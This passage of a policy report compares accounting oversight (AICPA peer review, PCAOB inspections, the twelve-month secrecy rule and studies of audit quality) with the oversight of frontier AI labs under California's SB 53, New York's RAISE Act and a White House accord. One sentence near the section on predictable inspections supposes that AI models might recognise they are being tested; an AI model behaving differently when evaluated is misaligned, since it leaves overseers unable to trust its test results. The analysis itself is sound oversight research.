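A government inspectorate would depend less on the labs but be more exposed to presidential control. The president's power to remove agency heads after *Trump v. Slaughter* makes little difference to the existing testing center, which is part of the Commerce Department and was never independent of the White House. It matters more for proposals to protect a new AI regulator by giving its commissioners fixed terms.

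The decision also weakens bodies one step removed from the government. The Supreme Court had already held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that the SEC could remove members of the PCAOB's board at will. Now that the president can remove the SEC's commissioners, he or she can use the SEC to change the PCAOB.

But the SEC had already replaced most of the PCAOB's board before the Slaughter ruling. A president who appoints an agency's chairman and fills its vacancies can change its direction without firing anyone, and Congress can do the same through the budget. Stronger legal protection against removal would therefore have slowed the changes at the PCAOB but might not have prevented them.

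Political control can also make inspections too harsh. An administration could tell inspectors to look for reasons to block a model from a lab that had criticised the administration, just as it could tell them to ignore a favoured lab's faults. Outsiders already struggled to judge the government's treatment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026. Inspectors with legal powers to enter a lab and delay its products would give a hostile president more ways to punish that lab.

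Audit firms influenced peer review through thousands of small choices, and researchers could detect the pattern because the reviews were public. Political interference at an AI inspectorate might involve only a few important decisions about a few labs, too few for a statistical test to reveal it. Congress could require the inspectorate to keep all draft findings and to record who removed any of them and why. Courts and congressional committees could then check whether a change of leadership had changed the findings. Nobody outside the PCAOB and the SEC can yet do this for the Big Four.

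## What is published and who uses it

Audit firms had less influence over PCAOB inspectors than over peer reviewers, but the inspectors published less about each firm as a whole. Unlike peer reviewers, they gave no overall grade, and the law limited what they could publish about a firm's quality control system.

### The twelve-month rule

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets the PCAOB publish criticism of a firm's quality control system only if the firm fails to address it "to the satisfaction of the Board" within twelve months of the inspection report. The SEC and state regulators receive the report, but investors and clients cannot read the confidential part.

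The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains how criticisms of a firm's quality control become public. The largest firms often discuss their fixes with PCAOB staff during the year, and the board judges the result afterwards. A firm whose fixes the board finds inadequate can ask the SEC to review the decision in private. If the SEC does not object, the PCAOB adds the original criticism to the report on its website. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) added such criticisms to two earlier reports.

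The criticism can be years old by the time it is published. In 2026 PCAOB staff illustrated the timetable with an inspection of audits for 2024. Inspectors visit in mid-2025, the report is dated 31 March 2026, and the firm has until 31 March 2027 to fix the fault. The board has taken from four months to three years after the deadline to make its decisions, so the public might first read about the fault at any time from July 2027 to March 2030. Publication shows only that the firm did too little in those twelve months. The PCAOB warns that publication does not rank the firm's system against its competitors' and does not reflect later fixes.

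The law explains only some of what the reports leave out. In *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, PCAOB board member J. Robert Brown says that the reports' form and content are mostly up to the PCAOB. An early board decided to publish only some kinds of audit fault, withhold the names of the audited companies and leave out descriptions of quality control. The PCAOB could probably grade the audits it inspects without a new law. Grading the quality control system would be harder, because a bad grade would reveal criticism that the law keeps confidential for a year.

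PCAOB's *2025 inspections procedures* says that an inspection report is not a "balanced report card or overall rating tool". Yet the PCAOB has charts on its website for comparing the results of firms it inspects annually. Without an official grade, readers make their own by counting faults, as Kramer did on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### Whether clients changed auditors

Hilary and Lennox's 2005 study, which found that rivals were harsher reviewers, also found that audit firms gained clients in the year after a clean review opinion and lost them after a bad one.

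Lennox and Pittman extended that data to 2007 and ran the same test on PCAOB reports. They counted the public companies that hired or dismissed each audit firm in the twelve months after its report. They excluded cases where the auditor had resigned, since a careful firm may drop a risky client.

| Result of the report | Reports | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
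| Peer review: clean, no weaknesses | 1,018 | 17% | 8% |
| Peer review: clean, with weaknesses | 900 | 18% | 15% |
| Peer review: modified or adverse | 64 | 6% | 27% |
| PCAOB: no weaknesses | 248 | 21% | 11% |
| PCAOB: one weakness | 148 | 20% | 12% |
| PCAOB: several weaknesses | 149 | 32% | 34% |

After a bad peer review grade, about four times as many firms lost clients as gained them. PCAOB reports had no statistically significant effect on whether firms gained or lost clients. Firms with several weaknesses did do worse than firms with none, and a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in twelve. But the gap shrank when Lennox and Pittman adjusted for a firm's size and its earlier client gains and losses.

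They also checked whether clients responded only to the most serious faults, whether disputes between firms and inspectors had obscured the results, and whether some clients wanted a lax auditor. They found no response in any of these checks. However, the evidence comes mostly from small firms. Half of the inspected firms had no more than about three public clients, and only ten of the 545 PCAOB reports concerned the Big Four.

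To find out what made peer review reports useful, Lennox and Pittman separated faults in a firm's quality control system from faults in its audits. The link between reported faults and lost clients was roughly two to four times as strong for quality control faults as for audit faults. The overall grade mattered too. Clients had therefore responded mainly to quality control faults and the overall grade, both of which the PCAOB leaves out.

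A grade also has to cover work that the reader cares about. In 2004, peer reviewers stopped examining audits of public companies but continued to give the same grades. Public companies then responded about a fifth as strongly to a bad grade as they had before.

### Reports that arrive late

Lennox and Pittman put the median delay between the end of an inspection and the report at 7.7 months, although another passage in their paper gives 8.7. Companies usually appoint auditors once a year, so many would have chosen their next auditor before the report appeared. Because news of a bad inspection might have leaked early, Lennox and Pittman also counted clients from the day each inspection ended, but still found no response from clients.

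The PCAOB later published its inspection reports sooner, but the improvement did not last. Its reports on the 2024 inspections of the six largest firms came out in March 2025, which the PCAOB said was five months earlier than the previous year's. It published the 2025 results in August 2026, about five months later in the yearly cycle.

Peer review had a different timing problem, because firms were reviewed only every three years. An experiment by Payne (2003), which Löhlein summarises, found that reviews every three years did not let clients identify the better auditors, though yearly reviews would have.

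### What bankers, audit committees and investors did

Surveys suggest that few people used peer review reports. Löhlein describes several:

- Bankers and auditors told File and colleagues (1992) that a peer review report affected their view of an auditor less than the firm's size or knowledge of the industry.
- Schneider and Ramsay (2000) found that peer reviews did not directly affect bank officers' willingness to approve a line of credit.
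- Almost two-thirds of the audit committees surveyed by Woodlock and Claypool (2001) did not consider peer review reports when recommending an auditor.
- More than 90 percent of the accounting firms surveyed by Elsea and Stewart (1995) doubted that their clients were interested in the results.

These surveys are consistent with the client data. If a third of audit committees read the reports, a firm could still lose some business after a bad grade. A company choosing an auditor also has more reason to read the auditor's review than a banker deciding whether to lend to that company.

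Later research mostly found that people did respond to PCAOB reports. Löhlein reports that Daugherty and colleagues (2011) found that companies were more likely to dismiss auditors with unfavourable reports, and that companies that did so were more likely to hire auditors with clean ones. Abbott and colleagues (2013) found that companies dismissed small audit firms more often when inspectors had criticised the firms for missing breaches of accounting rules. Offermanns and Peek (2011) studied 358 reports issued between 2005 and 2010 and found that the share prices of the audit firms' clients moved about 29 percent as much around the reports as they did when companies announced their profits.

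These results suggest that the market did not ignore the PCAOB. It is also unclear whether publishing quality control faults would have made a large difference. Daugherty and colleagues found no evidence that audit firms lost clients after the PCAOB published faults they had failed to repair. This conflicts with what Lennox and Pittman inferred from peer reviews, but peer reviewers described a firm's current faults, while the PCAOB published faults that were more than a year old. Nobody has tested how clients would respond to prompt disclosure by an independent inspector.

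### The argument over secrecy

The PCAOB's main argument for the twelve-month rule is that it encourages firms to fix their problems. Its *Board Issues Releases on Process for Firms to Address Quality Control Criticisms* calls the rule an "incentive-based framework", in which a firm that does so avoids embarrassment. Secrecy could also make firms more candid about the causes of a fault, and it protects clients from doubts about accounts that may be sound.

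There is some evidence that firms fix the problems inspectors find. Accounting Today's *PCAOB* reported that after the first inspections of the Big Four, the board decided that all four had adequately addressed its criticisms within a year, so it never published them. More recently, the PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper that the board has not endorsed, examined 34 firms and found that the board was far more likely to accept a firm's response to a new criticism than to a repeated one.

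But "satisfactory" describes the firm's effort more than the result. According to the staff paper, well-designed and well-documented changes can outweigh bad results in later inspections, so a criticism can stay secret even while inspectors keep finding the same problem. The repeated criticisms show that some firms failed to solve a problem in their first year. In one unsuccessful case, only two of the seven partners who needed training attended it. All 34 firms worked under the secrecy rule, so the paper cannot show whether they would have acted more slowly if the criticism had been public.

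Nobody appears to have measured whether secrecy makes firms more candid. Peer review offers indirect evidence that publication has a drawback, since firms with bad public grades were more likely to change reviewers or leave the scheme. PCAOB inspectors can demand a firm's documents, but they depend on the firm for a frank explanation of what went wrong. This explanation matters because the staff paper found that repairs worked best when they addressed a specific cause. A firm might be less willing to write it down if competitors could later read it.

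Experiments partly support the concern for clients. Löhlein reports that Wainberg and colleagues (2013) asked experienced managers to choose an auditor using PCAOB reports. The managers concentrated on striking individual faults and neglected statistics showing how common they were. Robertson and colleagues (2014) found that bad news in the reports affected executives more than good news did. These findings are at least as much a reason to publish faults with better context, such as an overall grade, as to withhold them.

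Opponents of secrecy argue that clients have a right to know. Fred Lipman, who headed an association of audit committee members, told CFO that the confidential part of a report could describe weaknesses that threaten the quality of a client's audit. The client data supports this view, because companies acted on such information when peer reviewers published it. Secrecy also hurts good firms, because they cannot prove that their systems are sound. In a survey by Newman and Oliverio (2010), 76 percent of audit firms with clean PCAOB reports wanted an overall measure of quality, though these were the firms most likely to benefit from one.

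The profession's Center for Audit Quality warns that the reports can be misread. It cites a survey in which 80 percent of institutional investors agreed that performance figures "without sufficient context" are inadequate for judging an audit or a firm. Few people would disagree with that, and the result does not show that investors want less information. The Center has also asked for reports that are more useful for decisions.

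PCAOB staff have considered a compromise. In discussion slides released on 24 August, they suggest rating each audit finding by severity, with "audit failure" or "not independent" at the top (PCAOB, 2026). Quality control faults would also be rated, the worst as "critical improvement(s) required", but this part would stay confidential under the twelve-month rule. Clients would know better how serious each published audit fault was, but could still hire a firm without knowing that inspectors had given its quality control the worst rating.

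There is a reasonable case for a period of secrecy, but a weaker one for keeping criticisms secret permanently once a firm has fixed them. If the PCAOB eventually published every serious criticism and noted whether the firm had fixed it, firms would still have a strong reason to fix problems. They might be somewhat less candid, though nobody knows by how much.

### What the public can learn about AI labs

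No official body grades AI labs' safety practices, and most public information about them comes from the labs themselves. When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a report, often called a system card, on its tests for dangerous abilities and its safeguards. These reports can exceed a hundred pages and are far more detailed than anything an audit firm publishes about a single audit. But the lab chooses what to test and how to describe the results, and the reports cover the model much more fully than the lab's security or how its managers make decisions.

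Labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they intend to take as models become more dangerous. A framework is closer to an audit firm's policy manual than to a review, because it does not show whether staff follow it.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research publish some of their findings, separately or in a lab's report, though labs have sought control over what the evaluators publish. If a report does not mention a fault, readers may not know whether the evaluator found none or could not disclose one.

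Government testers publish selectively too. The American testing center's recent public assessments are of Chinese models, although it has also tested American labs' unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute has published an account of its own failed test. The EU's code of practice asks labs to publish summaries of what they send the AI Office only when the summaries are needed to assess or reduce a serious risk. The White House accord of September 2026 does not require the outside auditor's results to be published.

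California and New York have made some disclosure compulsory. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

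Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of details they removed as far as those concerns allow.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

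New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and has since been amended to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar publications, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an independent audit of a lab's practices.

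### A security weakness repaired in ten months

Suppose an outside reviewer reports in February 2027 that several hundred employees at a lab could copy its best unreleased model without setting off an alarm. There is no sign that anyone has done so. The lab fixes the weakness in December, ten months later. The table applies the two accounting rules by analogy and the AI rules as they stand.

| Disclosure rule | What a reader could learn before the repair | What a reader could learn afterwards |
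|---|---|---|
| Peer review before 2002 | Probably a modified grade and a description of the weakness | The same, until a new review replaces it |
| PCAOB's twelve-month rule | Nothing about the weakness | Nothing, if the inspector accepts the repair |
| California's SB 53 | The lab's general account of its security | Any material change to the published framework, with the reason for it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
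| White House accord | Nothing, unless the lab chooses to disclose it | Nothing, unless the lab chooses to disclose it |

The peer review rule would give customers the most information, but it would also expose a lab's weaknesses to thieves before the lab had fixed them. Accounting has no close equivalent to this danger, since a stranger can do little with the news that an audit firm trains its staff badly. Labs therefore have a better argument for temporary secrecy than audit firms do.

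If the repair had taken fourteen months, the PCAOB's rule would have allowed publication, but the state laws would not have required it, because an undetected theft risk is not a critical safety incident. In California, even theft of the model counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Under these laws, the lab would have no deadline for the repair and would not face publication if it delayed.

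The state laws give the lab one reason to be careful. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a developer is following its own framework. A lab that knew about the hole would risk breaking the law if it claimed that its protections were working as described. But to enforce the law, the state would have to find out that the lab knew, perhaps from a whistleblower, whom the law protects in some circumstances.

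Computer security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the company responsible, allow a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publish. A reviewer of AI labs could do the same, but allow longer for complicated repairs and omit technical details that would help an attacker. In this example, readers would learn in early 2028 that the lab had left its best model poorly protected for ten months and that the reviewer had confirmed the repair, neither of which they would ever learn under the PCAOB's rule.

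## Whether the checked firms do better work

Checking audit firms is worthwhile mainly if they do better audits as a result. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe audit quality directly, and even a careful auditor may miss a well-hidden fraud. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, and the choice of measure affects how much a study can show.

### How researchers measure audit quality

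Four measures appear in most of the studies:

- Restatements are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. They show that the auditor missed an error.
- Abnormal accruals are unusually large accounting adjustments. They can mean that the auditor is letting managers move profit between years.
- Going-concern warnings are auditors' statements that a client may not survive. A weak auditor may withhold one to avoid losing the client.
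- Investors' response to earnings is the change in a company's share price when its profit differs from analysts' forecasts. The price should move more if investors trust the figures.

Each measure can mislead. A restatement occurs only if somebody finds the error, so stricter checking can increase the number at first. PCAOB reports from 2003 to 2005 disclosed 84 restatements connected with inspection findings (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*). Accruals depend on a company's managers as well as its auditor. More going-concern warnings may mean that auditors have become more independent, more competent or just more nervous. Investors' trust may be misplaced.

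### Studies of peer review

Most studies of peer review compared firms that had undergone it with firms that had not. Deis and Giroux (1992) studied small firms that audited school districts in Texas and found that the peer-reviewed firms did better work. Their measure of quality was unusually good because, as Rose explains, the Texas Education Agency examined the working papers of selected audits. Krishnan and Schauer (2000) checked whether not-for-profit organisations had disclosed what accounting rules required, and found better compliance among clients of peer-reviewed firms. Rollins and Bremser (1997) found, according to Löhlein, that reviewed firms were also less likely to receive SEC sanctions.

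O'Keefe, King and Gaver (1994) found no significant relationship between auditors' participation in peer review and violations of reporting standards in a sample of California school district audits. The audit clients were much like those in the Texas study, but the Texas officials had looked at working papers, so peer review may have improved auditors' testing more than their finished reports.

The favourable results do not prove that peer review improved firms' work, because until 1988 firms could choose whether to take part. Careful firms could expect to pass and advertise the result, while careless firms had good reason to stay out. The reviewed firms would then have looked better even if the reviews had changed nothing. Giroux and colleagues (1995) found that reviewed firms charged higher fees but not higher hourly rates, which suggests that they spent more time on each audit, but they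 may have done so before they volunteered.

Grant, Bricker and Shiptsova (1996) avoided this problem with laboratory experiments. Participants found it hard to maintain high average quality without outside checks, and quality rose under peer review. But a laboratory game leaves out much of what happens in a real review. Almost all the practising auditors surveyed by McCabe and colleagues (1993) said that peer review helped firms comply with professional standards, but almost half doubted that it made firms more likely to detect a serious misstatement. Only a third of the auditors surveyed by Felix and Prawitt (1993) said that peer review had improved their practices.

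Ehlen and Welker (1996) asked firms whether peer review was more "cosmetic" than "substantial". More than a third of firms in the AICPA division that included public company auditors said it was, compared with almost two-thirds in a separate AICPA programme that kept its results confidential. Publication may have made firms take reviews more seriously, although the two programmes also attracted different kinds of firm.

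### Separating the effect of inspection from other changes

Many studies of inspection use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose inspections begin in 2004 for one group of audit firms but not another, and researchers record the share of each group's clients that publish misstated accounts.

| | Before 2004 | From 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected firms | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
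| Uninspected firms | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

A comparison of the later years alone would credit inspection with an improvement of only one point. A comparison of the inspected firms before and after 2004 would credit it with four. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the uninspected group from the change in the inspected group:

(8 − 12) − (9 − 10) = −3 points

Initial differences between the two groups, which were the problem with the peer review studies, don't by themselves bias this estimate. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without inspections. If something else affected only the inspected firms in 2004, the estimate will include its effect too.

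A lot else changed at that time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made executives certify their companies' accounts and required independent audit committees. From November 2004, it required auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The same law made every American auditor of public companies subject to inspection. In *Blind Spots*, an early version of a study of foreign auditors, Phillip Lamoreaux argued that American data alone could not isolate the effect of inspections.

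### Investors' trust in the accounts

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019), the most direct comparison of inspection with peer review, relies on the PCAOB's staggered introduction of inspections. The PCAOB made limited visits to the Big Four in 2003, began full yearly inspections of large firms in 2004, and spread the first inspections of small firms over three years. Clients also published their accounts at different times of year, so the new system reached them on different dates.

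Gipper and colleagues measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around its earnings announcement, relative to the size of the earnings surprise. They compared American clients of large audit firms with 579 foreign companies that also traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Before inspections began, an earnings surprise of 1 percent moved an American company's share price by 3.7 percent. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4 percent, an increase of almost a fifth after allowing for the change in the comparison group. The effect was weak after the limited visits of 2003 and stronger after the first full inspections.

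They also tested other explanations. The change was at least as large at companies exempt from the new audits of internal controls, though it should have been smaller there if those audits had caused it. It was not greatest among Andersen's former clients, though it should have been if companies had simply become more open after Enron.

For small audit firms, Gipper and colleagues compared clients of firms that had already had their first inspection with clients of firms still waiting for one. The price response rose from 3.7 to about 4.7 percent. More frequent visits cannot explain the increase, because inspections came about every three years, as peer reviews had. However, the sample was small, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Gipper and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between companies. They attribute this to a shortage of data, since only 581 of the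 1,338 yearly observations came from companies with figures from both before and after inspection.

These results concern investors' trust, which publicity about the new regulator could have raised. The sample's pre-inspection years begin in 2001, when the Enron scandal was destroying confidence in peer review, so the study compares inspection with peer review at its least trusted. The study also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the PCAOB's new standards and heavier penalties. Gipper was a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz was an economic adviser to it, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

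The earlier draft by Gipper and colleagues gives an example of how inspections could improve audits that inspectors hadn't reviewed. In 2004 inspectors found the same mistake in classifying short-term debts in five of Deloitte's audits. Deloitte searched the rest of its practice and found three more cases. The PCAOB also warned other audit firms, which led more companies to correct their accounts. An inspector that visits every large firm each year is well placed to spread such a warning, but the AICPA could have done something similar with what its committee learned from peer reviews.

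### How auditors respond to criticism

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines how auditors responded when inspectors faulted the internal control audits that the 2002 law had introduced. Between 2005 and 2009 auditors gave fewer and fewer adverse opinions on controls, while more companies with materially wrong accounts received clean opinions. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing serious weaknesses, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine these audits more closely.

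DeFond and Lennox tracked how often inspectors faulted each firm's internal control audits from year to year, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year. Firms with higher fault rates responded by issuing more adverse opinions. They issued more of them to clients whose accounts were in fact misstated and so deserved them, which suggests that the auditors were not simply failing sound companies out of fear.

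The result is notable because earlier research, according to DeFond and Lennox, had generally found little evidence that inspections improved American audits. In interviews with other researchers, auditors said that inspectors mostly objected to reasonable differences in judgment. The PCAOB denies this and says that it reports a fault only when the auditor failed to obtain enough evidence.

*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) examined the same dispute using confidential PCAOB data that identified the inspected audits. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that in the year after an audit received a serious finding, the hours auditors spent on that client rose by 9 percent compared with audits that had not been inspected, and partners' hours rose by 20 percent. Two years later,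 the client was less likely to restate its accounts. Firms would hardly have used so much of their most expensive people's time if the faults had only been missing paperwork.

Passing an inspection, by contrast, reduced the quality of the audit the next year and the hours spent on it the year after that. Aobdia suggests auditors may relax because a pass makes another inspection of the same audit less likely, or may conclude they had been doing more work than necessary. Auditors who specialized in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients expected better work from them.

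Part of this pattern could be chance. A team that has an unusually bad year is more likely to receive a finding and would probably do better the next year anyway, while a team that passes after an unusually good year would probably do worse. This objection applies less to Aobdia's result that, when inspectors faulted one audit, the partner and the office responsible also worked longer on audits the inspectors had not seen.

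These wider effects matter because inspectors see little of a large firm's work. The PCAOB was inspecting about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, and 72 percent of all inspected audits passed. At those rates, a typical large firm would have 14 audits with a finding, 36 that passed and 950 uninspected. If inspection affected only the inspected audits, it could easily make more of them worse than better, because auditors may relax after a pass. Aobdia thinks the overall effect is positive and that more random selection would discourage auditors from relaxing.

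### Foreign auditors open or closed to inspection

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. Researchers could therefore compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not, which they could not do among American firms. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Before inspections began, the two groups did not differ noticeably.

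Lamoreaux compared auditors by whether inspectors could visit them, not by whether inspectors had already done so, so the prospect of a visit seems to have improved some auditors' work. The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed from the others in ways that also affected audits after 2004, but this is less likely to explain the whole result because there was no gap between the two groups earlier.

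Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, found that after their auditor received an inspection report with no faults, foreign companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. A clean report seems to have made lenders and investors more willing to provide money. This is evidence of confidence in audits, but it doesn't show that the audits were better.

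The effects Shroff found were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Inspection may therefore add less where another system already checks audits, as peer review did in the United States. But Lamoreaux found a benefit in places with and without a local audit regulator, so PCAOB inspection did more than make up for a missing regulator.

### Fewer firms and higher fees

Almost half of small audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2002 and 2004, according to DeFond and Lennox (2011), as summarised by Löhlein. Many left before inspectors reached them, apparently because they expected stricter oversight or thought that complying would cost more than the work was worth. The firms that left had more weaknesses, and more severe ones, and gave fewer going-concern warnings than the firms that stayed, so average quality could have risen even if none of the remaining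 firms improved.

Peer review seldom removed poor firms, whereas the prospect of inspection drove many of them out of the market, which is probably one of the clearest differences between the two systems. Their departure also left small public companies with fewer auditors to choose from. Daugherty and Tervo (2010) found that the small firms still in the market did not think inspections had improved audit quality, although large firms did.

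Companies also pay more for closely inspected audits. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that fees rose after inspectors reported more faults in a firm's internal control audits. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (Tanyi and Litt, 2017) compared firms outside the Big Four that had more than 100 public clients with those that had fewer. It found no significant difference between the two groups' clients from 2000 to 2003 in fees, misstatements or its other measures. After 2004, when the larger firms faced inspection every year and the smaller ones every three years, the larger firms' clients were less likely to misstate their accounts but paid significantly higher fees.

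Some of the gain may have come from a change of clients, because firms inspected every year became more likely to drop risky clients and take on safer ones. Some of the risky companies may have moved to firms inspected less often. Tanyi and Litt still found the difference in quality when they compared similar clients. Audits also improved, and fees rose, when a firm grew large enough to be inspected every year instead of every three years.

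Nobody has shown that these benefits outweigh the costs. Gipper and colleagues did not try to calculate the net benefit. Higher fees may pay for useful testing, but also for documents that auditors write mainly to satisfy inspectors.

### Inspections that auditors can predict

Large audit firms also inspect their own work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners could often predict when they would be inspected and which of their audits the inspectors would choose. Their teams then concentrated their effort on that audit. Effort returned to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team worked harder on the client's later audits.

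In this early draft, Aobdia and Petacchi found no change in the quality of clients' accounts and thought that the extra hours might have been inefficient. In the published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, they reported some improvement in the year of the inspection. They also found that clients' accounts improved after a bad rating, but only at firms where the PCAOB had not judged the internal inspection programme deficient. An outside inspector can therefore make a firm's own checks more useful by examining how well they work.

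A predictable inspection can still give a misleading picture of the firm. If a team spends extra hours on an audit it expects inspectors to review, a good rating for that audit doesn't show how well the firm does its others. The PCAOB chooses audits partly at random, which makes its choices harder to predict, but auditors can guess that large or risky clients are likely to be chosen. AI labs could also prepare for a test they expected, and their models might recognise that they were being tested.

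### How much this says about peer review

Most studies compare inspection with less inspection or none. Only one of the main studies measures a change from the old American system of peer review to the new system of independent inspection.

| Study | What it compares | What it can say about inspection versus peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Gipper and colleagues | Trust in accounts before and after inspections replaced peer review | A direct comparison, but it includes new standards and penalties |
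| DeFond and Lennox (2017) | Firms with higher and lower rates of PCAOB findings | Little, because inspectors examined all the firms |
| Aobdia | Inspected and uninspected audits, mostly within the same system | Little, although peer reviewers might also have changed auditors' effort |
| Lamoreaux | Foreign auditors open and closed to PCAOB inspectors | Some, because the benefit also appeared where a local regulator existed |
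| Tanyi and Litt | Yearly and three-yearly inspection | Some, because peer reviews took place only every three years |

There is fairly strong evidence that inspection improves audits, because studies with different designs and measures have similar findings. The evidence that it improves them more than peer review could is much weaker, because it is largely based on a change in investors' trust while the law was also changing and confidence in peer review had collapsed.

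Tanyi and Litt's results suggest that some of inspection's advantage over peer review came from more frequent visits, which the AICPA could have required of peer reviewers too. They found only a marginal improvement at firms inspected every three years, while Gipper and colleagues found a large rise in investors' trust at firms on the same schedule. Investors may have expected inspections every three years to improve audits more than they did, or the difference may come from the small samples. No study has compared inspection with a stronger form of peer review, in which an independent body chooses the reviewers, sends them every year, and doesn't let the firm withhold audits from them.

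Recent research has not settled the matter. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, February 2026) describes a planned study that has not yet produced estimates. The study is meant to show whether auditors work harder because they fear the current inspection or because a bad result would bring closer scrutiny in later years. If later scrutiny matters more, inspectors could get better work by concentrating on firms with poor records. If the current inspection matters more, they should be careful about visiting firms with good records less often.

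Their model starts from a simple equation:

r = q × π

The probability of a reported fault, r, is the probability that the work is faulty, π, multiplied by the probability that inspectors detect and report a fault if there is one, q. Suppose that 40 percent of audits are faulty and inspectors report half of those. The published rate will be 0.5 × 0.40, or 20 percent. It would fall to 8 percent if auditors improved until only 16 percent of their audits were faulty, or if the audits stayed the same and inspectors reported only a fifth of the faults. We therefore cannot explain a decline like the one at the Big Four that Kramer described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog from the published rate alone.

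Liu and Matsuno hope to separate the two by adding data on auditors' hours and comparing firms that face different levels of scrutiny because of their past results. They treat the inspectors' policy as stable over time, which would be a poor assumption for the years since the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board. They also leave out changes in fees and in how clients behave, so even a successful study would not measure all the costs and benefits.

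### What a study of AI labs would need

A study of AI labs would first need a measure of safety that does not depend on how hard the reviewer looks. A count of serious incidents would rise if better monitoring uncovered more of them, just as restatements can rise when inspectors get stricter. Researchers could instead run the same automated search over every lab's stored records from before and after its first review, and have people check a sample of the results. The search would be equally thorough for careful and careless labs if both had kept their records.

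The study would also need labs that had not yet been reviewed, because AI models change so quickly that incidents at one lab might rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the review. Reviews could start at different times, as PCAOB inspections did, and a lottery could decide which labs went first. Otherwise the most willing labs would probably volunteer, and the study would have the same problem as the early studies of peer review.

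The small number of labs limits what such a lottery could show. With twelve labs, there are 924 ways to choose the six that go first, so all six would improve more than all the others by chance only one time in 924. With four labs, there are only six ways to choose two, so even the strongest possible result, in which both reviewed labs improved more than the other two, would happen by chance one time in six.

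Researchers could get more data by choosing at random which model releases, security systems or teams the reviewers examined within each lab. But if the lessons from one review spread through the lab, as they spread through audit offices, the parts that nobody reviewed would improve too, and researchers would underestimate the benefit of review. This is the opposite of the problem that Aobdia's results on passing inspections suggest. Comparing parts of a lab that share few staff and leaving some whole labs unreviewed for comparison would help.

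To compare lab-to-lab review with government inspection, the lottery would have to assign some reviews to rival labs and others to inspectors. Both kinds of reviewer should have the same access, visit equally often and follow the same publication rules. Researchers should also record how much staff time and computing power each lab spends on safety before and after a review, and whether any increase lasts after the reviewer leaves.

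New laws could confuse the results. If inspections began in January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the inspections from those of the law. They should collect at least several months of data under the new law before the first inspection, because they could not reliably reconstruct that baseline later.

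## How far the accounting evidence applies to AI labs

Peer reviewers and PCAOB inspectors checked auditors, not the companies whose accounts the auditors examined. An AI lab resembles an audit firm in some ways and an audited company in others, and several lessons from accounting depend on which comparison one makes.

### Is a lab more like an auditor or a company?

A lab's safety staff test a model and judge whether it is fit for release, much as auditors test a client's accounts and give an opinion. If the lab is the counterpart of an audit firm, lab-to-lab review corresponds to peer review, and government inspection corresponds to PCAOB inspection.

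Auditors judge other companies' accounts, whereas a lab judges its own product and loses sales if the result is unfavourable, so it is closer to a company preparing its own accounts. If labs correspond to audited companies, private AI auditors correspond to audit firms. Peer review would then mean AI auditors checking one another, and the PCAOB's counterpart would be the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

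| Lesson from accounting | If a lab is like an audit firm | If a lab is like an audited company |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers missed about two in five faulty audits | A rival lab may miss many faults in the work it examines | AI auditors may miss many faults in one another's audits |
| Most firms changed reviewers after a bad grade | Labs should not choose which rival reviews them | AI auditors should not choose their own reviewers |
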